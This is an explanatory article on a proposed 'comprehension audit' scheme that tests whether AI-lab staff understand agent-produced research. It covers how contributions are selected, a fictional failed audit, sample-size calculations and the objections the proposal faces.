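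**Selection.** Auditors examine what the paper calls contributions, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution may consist of many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs. One warning sign is rising output with fewer review comments, which the same researchers found in public AI projects. The auditors then study the code, designs and results without telling the team. At this stage they can drop a contribution they didn't pick at random, but must explain why in writing.

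The team gets short notice of the meeting, which lasts up to about 90 minutes. Participants may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or suggest answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process must have at least one person who understands it thoroughly. For the findings, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general often can't.

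The paper includes a fictional example, which Claude drafted and the researchers edited. Five people have built a system that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, someone reviewed every pull request, and all the tests passed. The team's leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader answers that the system leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first, nobody in the room knows whether one ever has, and the team fails the audit.

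The auditors can pass a team, pass it on condition that it fixes a less serious gap by a deadline, or fail it. One critical gap is enough to fail. In a second fictional example, an engineer can't say why a test score swung by six points and justifies ignoring it with a flawed argument. The team still passes, because the engineer knew the possible causes and had recorded the decision to move on. The auditors grade how well a team understands its work rather than the quality of the science, so a team can pass with a wrong result.

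After a failure, the laboratory has to stop developing the contribution and pause all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on it. Work resumes once the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A group that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A team that doesn't hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions until it does. Failing must not count against anyone in a performance review, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

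### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a tiny share of a laboratory's work, but they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding, which a fairly small random sample can reveal.

Suppose a fraction f of all contributions would fail an audit. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance d of finding at least one failure is therefore

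d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed:

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

If 25% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one, n is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or 16.01. This rounds up to 17, since 16 audits fall just short of 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
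|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would work well if 25% of contributions were bad. If only 5% were, the auditors would find a bad one in just 58% of quarters, so they would have to rely more on warning signs. Seventeen passes in a row wouldn't prove that all is well, because that would happen about one time in 20 even if 16% of contributions would fail an audit.

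The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17.

Audits could also improve the projects that aren't audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. A researcher who might have to explain any of her projects next month has a reason to read all of them now. This could be the main benefit of audits, though it depends on people believing an audit is reasonably likely.

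### Objections to the audits

The meetings would take little of the laboratory's time. For a trial of 22 audits over three months, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, or about seven hours of laboratory staff time per audit. The estimate excludes the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. It also excludes delays from stopping work, because the trial wouldn't stop any. If audits were binding, the largest burden would probably be the time researchers spent keeping up with what their agents had done, which is the purpose of the audits.

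People might cram for the meeting. The short notice and the follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can compare the answers with records from when the team did the work. Auditors would also have to allow for someone who understood an experiment in March but has forgotten the details by June. Good notes would help, and the auditors can count missing documentation against a team.

The auditors' independence is harder to secure. An auditor that depends on a laboratory for income or access has a reason not to fail it, and there are only a few leading laboratories to work for. The paper proposes that a separate board oversee the auditors and, ideally, that audits be compulsory and laboratories not choose who conducts them. The researchers acknowledge that, for now, evaluators mostly rely on laboratories to volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators access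 like that of employees, which would make audits practical, but neither has agreed to let them test what staff understand.

Competition could weaken the scheme even if the auditors are honest. A failed audit would hurt a laboratory most just before a release, when it has the strongest reason to argue for an exception. Bodkin and colleagues reply that laboratories don't want to lose track of their own systems and already compete to look safe. These motives may persuade a laboratory to start audits, but probably not to accept a month's delay while its rivals carry on. Bodkin and colleagues say the strongest protection would be rules that bind all the competing laboratories.

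Proposals to slow AI development could give people more time to review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Staff could use that time to catch up on unread work, but the wait wouldn't require them to, and older models would presumably keep producing more.

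Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading laboratory, and the researchers describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a trial in which two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes. The grading rules would have to be clear enough for the auditors to agree at least 90% of the time. The trial would also test whether warning signs, such as a fall in review comments, predict gaps in understanding.

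If the auditors found no gaps, however, the trial couldn't show whether staff understood everything or the auditors had missed gaps in their understanding. It would help to plant test cases. A laboratory could ask a few volunteers to accept an agent's work without reading it, keep that work out of any real model, and see whether the auditors could tell.
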